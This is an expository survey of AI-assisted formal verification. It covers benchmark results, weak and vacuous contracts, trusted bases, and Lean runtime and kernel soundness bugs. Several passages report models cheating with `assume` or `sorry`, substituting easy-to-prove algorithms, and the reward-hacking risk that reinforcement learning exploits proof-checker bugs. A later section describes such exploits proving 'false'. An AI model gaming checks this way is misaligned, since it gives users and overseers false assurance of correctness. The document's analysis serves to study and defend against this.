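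Lean did not always have the lowest success rate. GPT-5.3 Codex, with 8 repair rounds, solved 11.7% in both Verus and Lean. With ten runs of 15 rounds each, OpenAI's freely downloadable model GPT-OSS-120B did better in Lean (14.3%) than in Verus (10.4%).

Solvers also have a limit that interactive proof avoids: if the solver cannot find a proof, it may be impossible to express that proof in the tool. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines the two approaches in a verifier inside Lean, which sends what it can to automatic provers and leaves the rest for interactive proof. One of the paper's programs decides whether a number is not prime by trying divisors up to its square root. The automatic provers prove 14 of its 15 verification conditions. A person or a model has to prove the last one step by step, because it is the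 mathematical fact that makes it safe to stop at the square root. Wesselink and his co-authors also report that small changes in a proof's structure can affect the solver's performance, and that a Dafny file can fail as a whole even though each of its conditions passes alone.

The number of attempts matters at least as much as the tool. AxDafny's lead over a single attempt by GPT-5.5 is only rough evidence of this, because it compares a whole system with a bare model. On DafnyBench, which allows a better comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 68.5% of the programs in one attempt and on 92.7% inside AxDafny, with most of the gain in the first five attempts. The benefit varies by model. On AlgoVeri's Dafny tasks, repeated repair almost tripled the success rate of Gemini 3 Flash, while GPT-OSS-120B stopped improving early.

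### How fast the numbers move

VeriContest measures how well models write code, contracts and proofs separately. GPT-5.5, the best of ten models, wrote correct code from a description for 97.5% of the problems, but a correct contract for only 57.2%. When it received both the contract and the code, it proved that the code met the contract for 13.8%. Xie's team concluded that proofs and contracts are the main bottlenecks for current models.

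Five months later, proofs were largely no longer the bottleneck. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, report that Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,007 problems in a slightly different version of the benchmark. They work for Asymptotic, which makes the verifier they tested. The verifier translates Rust code and its contracts into Lean, and the 1,007 problems became 1,325 theorems. The model had up to 40 official checks for each theorem and could run Lean without limit between them, but 71% of the proofs passed at the first official check and none needed more than seven. The median proof cost $1.20.

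This isn't directly comparable with the 13.8%, because the model, the verifier and the budget all changed. Two results suggest that the model made much of the difference. Opus 5.5 failed on only one of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs when the same team ran it under the benchmark's own Verus protocol. In a small test on ten theorems, where only the model changed and the tools and budget stayed the same, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none, while its successor Haiku 5.5 proved all ten at every setting above the lowest.

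The experiment starts from a finished contract, so it does not address the other bottleneck. Restating the contracts for the new tool could also introduce errors. A conversion program restated 768 of them and Claude restated the other 239. Test cases confirmed 658 of the restated contracts. Relying mainly on an AI agent, the team checked 171 of the other 349 individually, but only a sample of 40 from the remaining 178. The team found no wrong or weakened contracts.

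### Whole projects, and programs that are easy to prove

In Vero, the agents had to write the code for a whole project and prove every specification. Ye's team counted a project as solved only if all its proofs were complete, because a missing proof could hide a bug. GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight, and Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 at medium effort completed two each. The Claude models were still writing proofs when their 90 minutes ran out, so they may have completed fewer projects partly because they were slower.

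The unfinished projects mostly lacked shared invariants and lemmas. In a large project, many specifications depend on the same few of these, and some lemmas depend on others. Across the agents whose results Ye's team compared, specifications that needed no helper lemma passed 83.9% of the time, while those that needed a chain of four or more lemmas passed 50.6% of the time. All of these models predate Opus 5.5, so the totals may already be out of date.

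Models that choose their own algorithm tend to choose one that is easy to prove. Ye's team found that agents proved 201 of 250 specifications with the original algorithms and all 250 when they could choose their own. In five cases that the team examined, the agent had replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler and slower one. These programs satisfy their contracts, which set no limit on running time. Breen and his colleagues compiled 127 verified AxDafny solutions to easy and medium problems into Python and ran the original contest tests. Only 38 passed. The other 89 ran out of time or memory, but none gave a wrong answer. Part of the slowness came from the way Dafny translates its data types into Python.

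AlgoVeri's figures already exclude such substitutions, because a second model checked whether each accepted program used the requested algorithm. This check lowered Gemini 3 Flash's success rate in Dafny from 55.8% to 40.3%. It rejected some programs for using a simpler algorithm and others for cheating, for example with `assume` or its Lean counterpart `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof. Cheating also occurred in Vero, where the grader had rejected the best agent's proof as a trick for 14% of the specifications the agent left unproved.

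### AlphaProof Code and the Signal library

On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaProof Code had formally verified parts of libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. Signal's protocol is also the basis of encryption in WhatsApp and Google Messages.

According to Libnanews' *Signal*, the team proved theorems about the machine code of libsignal, compiled for Linux on AArch64, the 64-bit version of the Arm processor design. The theorems cover PQXDH, which two phones use to first agree on a secret, and the Triple Ratchet, which keeps changing the keys during a conversation. They state that messages remain confidential, that the parties are who they claim to be, and that certain protections survive if an attacker temporarily gets into a device. Because the proof starts from the compiled program, it would also expose errors the compiler introduced.

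To prove anything about Signal, the agents first had to describe in Lean how the processor's instructions, its memory and Linux processes behave. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, a little over 1.2 million lines of Lean cover the reasoning behind the protocol, and another 5.3 million connect that reasoning to the individual instructions of the binary.

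People worked mainly on the specifications. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that researchers and several models together turned Signal's security goals into formal statements, and human experts reviewed every one. Agents running on Google's Gemini model wrote the proofs. Other agents then audited the result and flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to recheck. Libnanews puts the parts that must be taken on trust, the specifications and the description of the machine, at about 26,000 lines. This is proof-carrying code on a large scale. A sceptical reader still has a lot to read in those 26,000 lines, but can leave some 6.5 million others to Lean's checker.

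The team also tested whether the system could recognise faulty code. They reintroduced two previously fixed bugs into a separate copy of the library, and in both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the faulty version was insecure. Such a proof is stronger evidence than a failed verification attempt, which might only mean that an invariant was too weak.

The project took four weeks. Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026) reports that the researchers acknowledged they had a head start because the Signal Foundation had already verified smaller pieces of the code. Google did not disclose the cost, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether an ordinary software company could afford a similar project.

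The theorems don't cover the rest of the Signal app or the phone it runs on, so they don't support the conclusion Tom's Hardware drew from the proof, that "Signal is safe". Even inside the library, the proof assumes that the basic cryptographic functions meet their contracts. DeepMind's researchers were more cautious and called the work a proof of concept. One of them, Swarat Chaudhuri, said that they did not want AI to produce both the goals and the proofs without control.

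### Triples in plain language

HoarePrompt, a method that Dimitrios Bouras and colleagues published in 2025, uses the structure of Hoare logic without a formal contract or a proof checker. A language model goes through a program piece by piece and describes in ordinary English which states are possible after each piece. For a loop, it describes the first few passes and generalises from them. The model then judges whether the annotated program meets the task description. In the paper's experiments, this worked better than asking a model directly whether a program was correct.

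The method is attractive because most programs have only an informal description, and it doesn't require anyone to translate that description into logic. But nothing checks the model's steps. For the SumTo program, a model might write that after the loop "k equals n and total is the sum of the numbers from 0 to n". This is true if n is at least zero, but if n is −3, the loop never runs and k remains 0. A Dafny user who deleted the line `requires n >= 0` would get an error, whereas HoarePrompt finds the missing case only if the model happens to include it. Its result is the model's judgement, which may be wrong and which the recipient has to take on trust.

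## Specifications that are too weak or say nothing

A proof checker can settle whether code meets its contract, but not whether the contract describes what somebody wanted. Take the task "return the largest element of a list". For [5, 3, 7] the right answer is 7. Here are four postconditions that a person or a language model might write for it:

| Postcondition | Results it allows for [5, 3, 7] | A wrong program that satisfies it |
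|---|---|---|
| none | every integer | return −4 |
| result ≥ 0 | 0, 1, 2, … | return 0 |
| result ≥ every element | 7, 8, 9, … | return the largest element plus 93 |
| result ≥ every element, and result is in the list | 7 | none |

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle et al., 2026) gives "result ≥ 0" as an example of a contract that looks meaningful but that a useless program can satisfy. It is also too strict, because a correct program violates it on [−3, −1], where the largest element is −1. The contract "result ≥ every element" allows 100 for our list. A program that always returns 100 fails this contract on any list containing 101, but a program that finds the largest element and adds 93 satisfies it. Requiring only that the result be in the list is also too weak, because a program that returns the first element, 5 in our list, would satisfy it.

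In Dafny, the full contract looks like this:

```
method Largest(xs: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires xs.Length > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < xs.Length ==> xs[k] <= m
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < xs.Length && xs[k] == m
```

It relies on the method having no `modifies` clause. If the method were allowed to change the array, it could set every element to 0 and return 0.

### Contradictions and assumptions

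It is easy to write a contradictory precondition by accident. Suppose somebody wants to restrict the method to strictly increasing arrays and adds this line:

```
  requires forall i, j :: 0 <= i <= j < xs.Length ==> xs[i] < xs[j]
```

The second `<=` should be `<`. As written, the condition includes the case i = j, which requires an element to be smaller than itself, so only the empty array meets it. The contract also requires a non-empty array, so no input meets both requirements, and a method that returns 0 satisfies the full contract.

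Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) define such defects exactly in *DafnyCert*. For an input x, let A(x) be the set of results the postcondition allows.

- A specification is *strong* if the precondition permits at least one input and A(x) has exactly one member for every permitted x.
- It is *weak* if A(x) has more than one member for some permitted x.
- It is *infeasible* if A(x) is empty for some permitted x.
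- It is *vacuous* if the precondition permits no input.

The first three postconditions in the table are weak, and the full contract is strong. Without `requires xs.Length > 0`, the full contract would be infeasible because an empty list has no largest element.

Silva's team checks for vacuous specifications by adding `assert false` to the end of a test method and running Dafny again. Dafny can prove "false" only if the assumptions leading to that point contradict each other. The solver may fail to find a contradiction, so a failed proof doesn't show that the precondition can be met. Finding one input that meets it, such as [5, 3, 7] for the original contract, does show this.

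A program can violate even a full contract and still pass verification if its proof relies on an unproved assumption. Dafny's verifier accepts a body for `Largest` that consists of `m := 0;` and an `assume` statement repeating the two postconditions. The attributes `{:axiom}` and `{:verify false}` also bypass proof obligations. Verus has similar constructs, so Xie and colleagues ran it with the `--no-cheating` option, which forbids them. Lean can list every axiom a finished proof depends on, and Serbanuta and colleagues accepted only proofs that used no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. Such checks are reliable and take little effort, but they don't cover faults outside the proof, such as a bug in the compiler.

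### "Verified but Vacuous"

Vempaty's team measured how often a language model's code passes verification without a meaningful contract. They rebuilt a method that Yue Li and colleagues published in 2025, in which a model writes a program in Dafny and a compiler translates the verified program into Python. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to generate ten programs for each task in HumanEval, a standard Python benchmark of 164 short tasks, and in two other collections. They then checked whether Dafny accepted each program, whether the program had any postcondition, and whether a postcondition referred to a predicate or function defined in the accompanying specification.

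| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs generated | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Share of accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Share of accepted programs with a postcondition that uses a specified predicate or function | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

Almost 95% of the accepted HumanEval programs had no postcondition at all. The likely reason is the example in the prompt, which the team copied from Li's paper. The example shows a method without a postcondition, followed by a main program with many `expect` statements that compare results with known answers. Dafny checks an `expect` statement when the program runs, but assumes it is true during verification. Dafny therefore proved mostly that these programs terminate and avoid run-time errors.

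Most of the programs still worked, and 92.6% of all HumanEval attempts passed the benchmark's basic tests. The evidence that the programs are correct comes from those tests, and the 99.1% figure has almost no bearing on whether their results are right.

The 1.9% calls for more caution than the 5.3% because, as Vempaty and colleagues stress, a missing reference does not prove a contract empty. The postcondition `r == 2 * x` fails their third check because it refers to no separate predicate, but it completely describes a method that doubles a number. A postcondition that refers to a predicate defined as "true" passes the check. The experiment also used only one model and one style of prompt, so we can't tell from it how common empty contracts are in general.

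The second half of the paper is about the team's own system, VCG, which rejects any component whose postconditions don't refer to its specification, so all of its verified components pass the third check by construction. On two Rust benchmarks, the team ran hidden tests on the programs in which every component was verified. Of 1,080 such programs for MBPP-Rust, 124 failed (11.48%), and of 1,545 for the LeetCode part of VeriContest, 229 failed (14.82%). A failure may mean the contract was wrong, but the translation to Rust, the test harness or a time limit can also cause one, so the percentages don't measure how often contracts are wrong. Nobody has repeated the measurement on another team's pipeline.

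In their results on VeriContest, 1,316 of the verified programs passed the hidden tests, but only 535 also passed the benchmark's full evaluation, which checks the generated contract too. In the other 59%, the code appeared to be right, so the problem was probably in the contract.

Vempaty's team asks anyone who publishes a verification rate to also publish at least one check of the contracts. According to their survey, many evaluations don't, though those by Xie's team and by Breen and colleagues are among the exceptions.

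### Running the contract on wrong answers

One can test a postcondition before any program exists. It should accept an input paired with a right answer and reject the same input paired with a wrong one. For [5, 3, 7], "result ≥ 0" fails this test because it accepts the wrong answer 0, and "result ≥ every element" fails because it accepts 100.

Xie's team built Post2Exe, which translates a Verus postcondition into a Rust program that can be run on such pairs. The wrong answers, a median of 2,610 per problem, came from deliberately broken versions of the correct program and from direct changes to correct outputs, such as adding one to a number or reversing a list. Post2Exe found 60 incomplete postconditions in the draft benchmark. One was for a task that asks for the first and last position of a number in a sorted list, or −1 twice if the number is absent, and it accepted the answer [−9, −8].

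The tool can't handle some conditions, such as those that quantify over infinitely many values. It failed to convert 152 of the 1,006 postconditions, and failures were more common for harder problems (18.0% of the hard LeetCode problems against 5.3% of the easy ones). Reviewers checked the unconverted postconditions by hand and found another 13 that were incomplete. A weak postcondition also passes if the test set contains none of the wrong answers it allows. For example, a set with only numbers below 7 would never expose "result ≥ every element" as too weak.

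For each sample input, Feng and colleagues' system searches at random for a second result that the postcondition would also accept. One draft contract, for a program that decides whether a list is a rotated sorted list, required only that the list have this property if the program returns "true". A program that always returns "false" satisfies this contract, and the search produced that counterexample. The team also found defects in about 10% of the reference specifications in VERINA and CLEVER, two published benchmarks for Lean. The method can wrongly flag a correct specification when a task has several right answers.

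### Changing the program

Another way to test a contract is to introduce a bug into the program and check whether verification fails. Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) automated this for Dafny in *MutDafny*, using 40 kinds of small change, such as replacing `<` with `<=` or deleting a statement. They produced 118,458 altered versions of 794 programs, examined 284 of those that still passed verification, and found five weak specifications.

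The yield is low because many changes don't affect what a program computes, and the verifier is right to accept those changes. For instance, a program that finds the largest element returns the same value whether it compares elements with `>` or `>=`.

Silva's tool DafnyCert, which builds on MutDafny, avoids this problem by also running both versions. It reports a specification as weak only if it has a second program that Dafny accepts and an input on which the two programs give different results. In one example, the only postcondition for a method that computes how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high was "result ≥ 0". DafnyCert replaced the whole body with `result := 0` and ran both versions on a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1. The original returned 462, not 0. The benchmark that the method came from had labelled this specification strong.

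For strong specifications, DafnyCert has Dafny prove that two results for the same input must be equal:

P(x) and Q(x, y) and Q(x, y′) implies y = y′

The contract for the largest element passes this test. Suppose m and m′ both satisfy it. Since m′ is in the list, m ≥ m′, and since m is in the list, m′ ≥ m. So m = m′.

Silva and colleagues applied the tool to 3,910 verified methods from two benchmarks and completed by hand the certificates it couldn't find. About 85% of the specifications were weak. In the larger benchmark's single-method files, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong were weak. People labelled the smaller benchmark and were wrong less often, but 19 of their 20 errors were also weak specifications labelled strong.

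A weak specification in this sense isn't always bad, since "Return the position of a largest element" has two right answers for [7, 3, 7]. A strong specification can also be wrong, even if it allows only one result. For example, the contract for the *smallest* element allows exactly one result for every list, so it would receive a certificate of strength even if the user had asked for the largest. Detecting this mismatch requires some other record of what the user wanted.

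Deliberately breaking code can also expose weak specifications in real systems. The implementation of IronFleet, a verified distributed system written in Dafny, executed each request exactly once, but its specification didn't require this. Silva's team recounts that researchers switched off the code that filters out repeated requests, and the system still passed verification.

### Clover

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) compares the code and its contract with each other and with the docstring, a comment that describes in English what the code does. One of its six comparisons is the usual Dafny proof that the code meets the contract. In each of the other five, Clover gives GPT-4 only one of the three items, has it reconstruct another, and checks whether the reconstruction matches the original. It compares contracts by having Dafny prove them equivalent, programs by running them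 on five inputs, and docstrings by asking GPT-4.

Suppose the docstring is "find the maximal element in an integer array" and the contract is "result ≥ 0". From the docstring, GPT-4 would probably write the full contract. Dafny can't prove it equivalent to "result ≥ 0", so Clover rejects the program. Clover also has GPT-4 write code from the contract alone, with the method renamed `foo` so that the model can't guess the task from its name.

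Clover's evaluation used 60 textbook programs and four incorrect variants of each. With ten tries per check, Clover accepted 52 of the correct programs (87%) and none of the 240 incorrect variants. Reconstructing the contract from the docstring was enough to reject all 60 variants that differed only in having a weaker contract.

These were short programs, each with a docstring precise enough to determine a single result for every input. Users rarely write descriptions that precise. Clover couldn't handle 17 of the 50 Dafny programs in an outside collection, two because their docstrings were too vague and 15 because they used auxiliary functions. The docstring comparison is also lenient, and GPT-4 often overlooked missing information. All six checks can pass if the docstring misstates what the user wants and the code and contract agree with it.

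### Asking the user

"Remove duplicates from a list" could mean that [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] becomes [1, 2, 3, 4] or [1, 3, 4]. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, uses this example to show that a program can fit a user's description and still not do what the user wanted. He argues that only the user can say whether a specification is correct, so tools should help users state what they want in a form that a machine can check. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) comes to a similar conclusion and proposes a specification language close enough to English for users who can't program to use.

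People who read a specification often miss what it leaves out. GPT-4 wrote a contract for a method that returns the common elements of two arrays. The contract required every element of the result to occur in both arrays and no element to occur twice. Expert reviewers labelled it strong, although the empty list always satisfies it. Two reviewers with a background in formal methods checked the 152 VeriContest postconditions that Post2Exe couldn't convert. They initially disagreed in 21 cases, and ten of these postconditions proved incomplete. A single reviewer might well have approved them.

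Concrete examples are easier to judge. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped to develop, generates several candidate programs from a request and looks for inputs on which their outputs differ. It then shows the user a possible result and asks whether it is right. For "find the shared elements from two lists", the question might be whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user answers no, TiCoder discards the programs that keep duplicates. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about generated code rose from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used benchmark tasks. The method also can't catch a misunderstanding that all the candidate programs share, because their outputs don't differ and the user never gets the question.

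### Is a complete specification as hard to write as the program?

*The Specification Spectrum* argues that a complete specification for a messy real-world application is often longer and harder to write than the application itself. Verification may then just move the work, and the mistakes, from the program to the specification, an effect the essay calls "specification inversion".

The median problem in VeriContest has 26 lines of specification for 33 lines of code, and even the best model in the original tests wrote correct contracts far less often than correct programs. That gap exists partly because models have seen much more ordinary code than formal logic. But some specifications are second programs. One VeriContest task is to reverse the digits of an integer and return 0 if the result is too large for 32 bits. The specification defines the right answer with a recursive function that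 takes off the last digit and appends it to a growing number, and the code does the same in a loop.

Other tasks are much easier to specify than to program, because a specification doesn't have to run efficiently, or at all. Feng's team specifies a prime as a number greater than 1 with exactly two divisors, and leaves it to the program to use the shortcut of checking divisors only up to the square root. The contract for a sorting routine stays the same however the routine works, so one careful review of the contract can serve many implementations. In a narrow field, a complete specification can even replace the program. Lahiri describes 3DGen, a system in which language models turn descriptions of network formats into a specialised notation and a verified compiler generates the code from it. It has produced parsers for 20 formats.

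How hard a specification is to write therefore depends on the task. It is short if a simple relation connects inputs and results, as with primes and sorting. If the rules are a long list of cases, as in a tax code, the specification has to contain the same list. Writing the list twice still helps somewhat, because an error goes undetected only if it is in both the program and the specification. This check is weaker when one model writes both from the same misreading.

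Many useful contracts are deliberately incomplete. A proof that a program never writes outside its own memory is worth having even if nobody has specified the program's results. But assuming the proof guarantees more than that is dangerous, because the code may do anything the contract leaves open, including revealing a secret through which of the permitted results it returns.

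## What a proof takes for granted

Even with a complete contract and a valid proof, a running program can do the wrong thing, because a triple is true of a model of the machine. The model determines what each statement does to the program state, and the triple covers every run that follows those rules. For example:

{true} size := n + 24 {size > n}

If the integers in the model have no upper limit, this triple is true. But an unsigned 64-bit integer on a real processor wraps around to 0 after 2^64 − 1, so for n = 2^64 − 1 the addition gives 23, which is less than n. The proof contains no mistake, and a verifier that modelled 64-bit integers would have rejected the triple. In 2026 this addition turned out to be a vulnerability in Lean's runtime library.

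The *trusted base* is everything that must be right for a proof to hold of the running program and that the proof does not cover. For a proof about source code it has at least six layers:

| Layer | What one assumes | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the language | Each operation does what its logical definition states. | A function that should return an empty string returns a full one. |
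| Compiler | The machine code behaves like the source code. | An optimisation removes a check that the program needed. |
| Runtime library | Routines for memory and files work as modelled. | A routine reserves too little memory. |
| Operating system | Files arrive unchanged, and other programs can't write to this program's memory. | A faulty driver overwrites the program's data. |
| Hardware | A memory cell keeps its value until the next write. | A stray particle flips a bit. |
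| Proof checker | It accepts only valid proofs. | It accepts a proof of 0 = 1. |

A fault in one of the first five layers leaves the triple true of the model, but the running program can violate it. If the proof checker is faulty, the triple may not even be true of the model.

Developers can move a proof closer to the code the machine runs, which changes the trusted base but doesn't eliminate it. DeepMind's proof about Signal's compiled library doesn't depend on a compiler being correct, but it does depend on an accurate description of the processor. SampCert, a Lean library that adds random noise to statistics to protect people's privacy, bypasses the Lean compiler with its own translator, so slides by Lean (2026) list that translator in SampCert's trusted base in place of the compiler.

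Sometimes tests are the only evidence that a program matches its verified model. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how Amazon develops Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. Amazon proves properties of a model written in Lean, but customers use a separate program written in Rust. Every night, about 100 million random tests compare the two. These tests are good evidence that the two agree, but proofs were supposed to improve on testing.

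The security firm Trail of Bits found a mismatch in the first layer of the table, which it describes in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). Lean has a function that extracts part of a string. When asked for one byte at an extremely high position, the function should return the empty string by its logical definition, but the compiled version returned the whole string. Lean's `native_decide` command runs compiled code and accepts the answer as proved. The firm used Lean's ordinary evaluator to prove that the extracted part was empty and `native_decide` to prove that it wasn't. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the firm could prove Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean's list of axioms for this proof contained an extra entry for `native_decide`, so anyone who accepts only the three standard axioms would have rejected it. That check doesn't help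 someone who proves a program correct in the ordinary way and then compiles it, since the compiled program could still have returned the wrong string.

### lean-zip

lean-zip is a Lean version of the compression library zlib, which ten AI agents wrote and proved correct. One of its main theorems amounts to this triple, with d as a logical variable:

{data = d and size of d < 2^30}
c := compress(data, level); r := decompress(c)
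{r = d}

Lean-zip's theorem is that, for any data smaller than one gigabyte and at every compression level, decompressing the compressed data succeeds and returns the original. (By June 2026, Lean's slides showed a version in which the caller chooses the size limit.) The theorem covers only data that lean-zip has compressed, not damaged or malicious files from elsewhere.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack by a Claude agent on the lean-zip library. Its author first removed all theorems and documentation, so that the agent wouldn't give up early on code it knew to be verified. Claude then ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed another program huge numbers of altered inputs and check for crashes. They ran lean-zip 105,823,818 times in about 19 hours. Tools that detect memory errors found none in the code that Lean had generated from lean-zip's source,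 but the campaign found two bugs in code that the proofs didn't cover.

The more serious bug was a heap overflow, a write past the end of a reserved block of memory, in Lean's runtime library. To store an array of n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes, because each array starts with a 24-byte header. A 156-byte ZIP file can list the size of its compressed data as 2^64 − 1 bytes. The addition then wraps round to 23, so the runtime reserves only 23 bytes and writes data from the file past the end of them. Every version of Lean 4 up to then had this bug. Lean's notes for version 4.29.1 (2026) report a fix on 14 April, along with checks that turn similar overflows into crashes.

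The second bug was in the archive parser, the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP headers. The parser passed the size given in the header to the runtime without checking it against the size of the file. A tiny file whose header gave a size of several exabytes therefore made the program run out of memory and crash, which is a denial of service. The agents had proved no theorems about the parser.

The malicious file that triggered the heap overflow also went through this parser. The runtime's allocation routine had an unwritten precondition, n ≤ 2^64 − 25. If somebody had written it down, an attempt to verify the parser would have failed at the call to that routine.

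One reading of the case is that verification worked wherever the agents applied it, and that the article's title is unfair because Lean never proved the faulty parts correct. The author points to a similar result from 2011, when Yang and colleagues tested the C compiler CompCert and found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes. The other reading considers the users, who run the whole program, so an attacker who gets in through a ZIP file does them the same damage whether the bug is in the runtime or in the proved code.

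Both readings fit the facts. The first helps developers decide what to verify next. People who had to open ZIP files from strangers in early April 2026 needed the second reading, because the round-trip theorem gave them no reason to feel safe. The absence of memory errors is also weaker evidence for the theorem than it seems, because Lean's type system excludes many such errors from any Lean program, and the fuzzers found none in the unproved parser's own code either.

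### A false proof that the Lean kernel accepted

In his slides of May 2026, de Moura, Lean's chief architect, predicted that AI agents trained by trial and error would find every shortcut, but called the kernel, Lean's proof checker, the one thing they couldn't fake. Eleven weeks later, on 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, and the kernel accepted it. (The conjecture is that repeatedly halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding 1, always leads to 1. It remains open.)

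De Moura explained the error in a postmortem, which the forum user skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The bug affected data types that contain themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose nodes each hold a list of trees. For such a type, the kernel generates a simpler auxiliary type and checks that. If a type had a *phantom* parameter, one that none of its fields uses, the parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type, so the kernel never checked the expression supplied for it. Someone could put a meaningless expression there and use it to prove "false".

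The part of Lean that processes ordinary source files catches such expressions. But a program written in Lean can send a definition directly to the kernel, and Kumar's proof used this route. The underlying theory was sound, and the mistake was in the code that implemented it.

On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "false" and reported it. The developers had a fix within an hour and released a corrected version the same day.

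Independent checkers gave mixed protection. The main one, nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, does check the spot that the kernel skipped. But a week-old copy of nanoda accepted Kumar's proof because of an unrelated bug, which nanoda's developers had fixed only a week before the report about the kernel. When an expression takes a field from a record, nanoda should check that the record is of the right type. The old version didn't, and Kumar's proof had such an expression in the place that the kernel ignored. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its developers had ported that part of the kernel's code, and Lean's own description of lean4lean (2026) cautions that it isn't really independent. Lean's notes for version 4.32.2 (2026) add that the exploit also worked against comparator, the recommended tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

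The Lean project has since turned the exploit into a standing test. Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"* shows that 15 checkers reject it, including current versions of the kernel, nanoda and lean4lean, while an old official version accepts it.

Lean's notes for version 4.33.1, dated 21 August 2026, describe one of the later bugs. When the kernel couldn't determine whether an expression was a proposition, it treated the expression as not being one. Nanoda also accepted the resulting false proof, though the developers believe that lean4lean doesn't have this bug. A second checker therefore helps, but two checkers can share a mistake even when different people wrote them.

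The same notes report a fault in the runtime library. On a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could overflow a 32-bit counter, corrupt the kernel's memory and eventually obtain a proof of "false". Lean's kernel is a program with its own trusted base, which includes the runtime that failed in lean-zip. Nanoda doesn't use that runtime and was unaffected.

Verifying a proof checker can also expose mistakes. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that the checker's developers had already found one soundness bug through their work on proving parts of it correct.

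### Why models put more pressure on checkers

A mathematician who uses Lean normally has an informal proof in mind and wants to know whether it works. If the kernel accepted an absurd argument, the mathematician would probably notice. When a model is trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which successful attempts get a reward, the reward may depend only on the checker's answer. A false proof that the checker accepts then earns the same reward as a valid one, and training makes both more likely. De Moura's slides quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who warns that proof assistants must have no backdoors because reinforcement learning is so good at finding them.

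The number of attempts matters too. Suppose one attempt in ten million finds a way to exploit the checker. Somebody who makes 10,000 attempts in a career has about a 0.1% chance of finding one, whereas a training run with 100 million attempts would produce ten on average. These figures are invented, but they show why decades of trouble-free human use are weak evidence that a checker is safe under automated search. The statement to be proved also matters, because a false statement has no valid proof, so any proof of it that the checker accepts is an exploit.

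Models could find such bugs by the summer of 2026. Lean's notes for version 4.32.1 (2026) credit Patrick Hulin with finding a kernel bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting that bug required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program could have cheated more simply. In August Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported another kernel bug that he had found with the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent wrote two exploits for it. Nanoda caught both exploits. People reported these bugs so that the developers could fix them, so we can't tell how often a model would exploit one unasked. But models do cheat with `assume` and `sorry` when a benchmark lets them, and a kernel bug would serve the same purpose and be much harder to spot.

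### Assumptions about the world

If a program's input comes from a sensor or a person, nobody can prove the precondition from the code, and it remains an assumption. It can still be written down. Take a program that fills a tank 100 cm deep and opens the inlet valve only if the level sensor reads less than 90. Let the logical variable h be the actual water level:

{reading is within 5 of h}
if reading < 90 then valve := open else valve := closed
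{valve = open implies h < 95}

The proof is short, because the valve is open only if the reading is below 90, and h is at most 5 more than the reading. An engineer has to measure whether the sensor is accurate to 5 cm. If it sticks at 60 while the water rises to 99, the program opens the valve and the tank overflows. The triple is still true, since its precondition was false. The triple also leaves out how far the water rises before the next reading, because the model has no clock. With a second sensor, the program could detect a disagreement, but one would then have to assume that the two sensors never fail in the same way.

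The tank's water level is at least a number. "The recipient consented" is harder to capture. Suppose a program sends messages only to people whose record is marked as consenting:

{sent = false}
if consented then sent := true
{sent implies consented}

This triple is true, and it guarantees that nobody whose record contains "no" gets a message. But Anna may have ticked the consent box herself, or a former partner who wants to harass her may have entered her address and ticked it. Every variable and memory cell has the same value in both cases, so every assertion about the program state is true in both or false in both. The program runs identically, but the message harms Anna only in the second case.

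No stronger postcondition can distinguish the two cases, because the difference lies outside the program state. The developers could bring part of it into the state by emailing Anna a link and recording consent only after somebody clicks it. That would stop the former partner unless he can read her email.

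## Which properties a triple can and cannot state

Triples also cannot state some properties that, unlike Anna's consent, depend only on the program. One such property is that at least one input makes the program shut down. Someone who lets a language model maintain a program might want to be sure that this still holds after every change.

### A triple limits pairs of states

Each program C has a set of pairs (s, s′) such that some run of C starts in state s and finishes in state s′. The program x := x + 1 has the pairs (0, 1), (1, 2) and so on. A program that sets x to 0 or 1 at random has two pairs for each starting state, and a program that never finishes has none. P and Q can be any sets of states, including sets that no formula can describe, so the results don't depend on a particular assertion language.

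A triple {P} C {Q} forbids a pair of initial and final states (s, s′) if P is true of s and Q is false of s′. If the triple contains a logical variable n, it must hold for every value of n, so it forbids the pair if any value of n makes P true of s and Q false of s′. Let R be the set of pairs the triple allows. The triple is true exactly when every pair of C belongs to R. For {x = n} C {x = n + 1}, R contains the pairs in which x grows by one.

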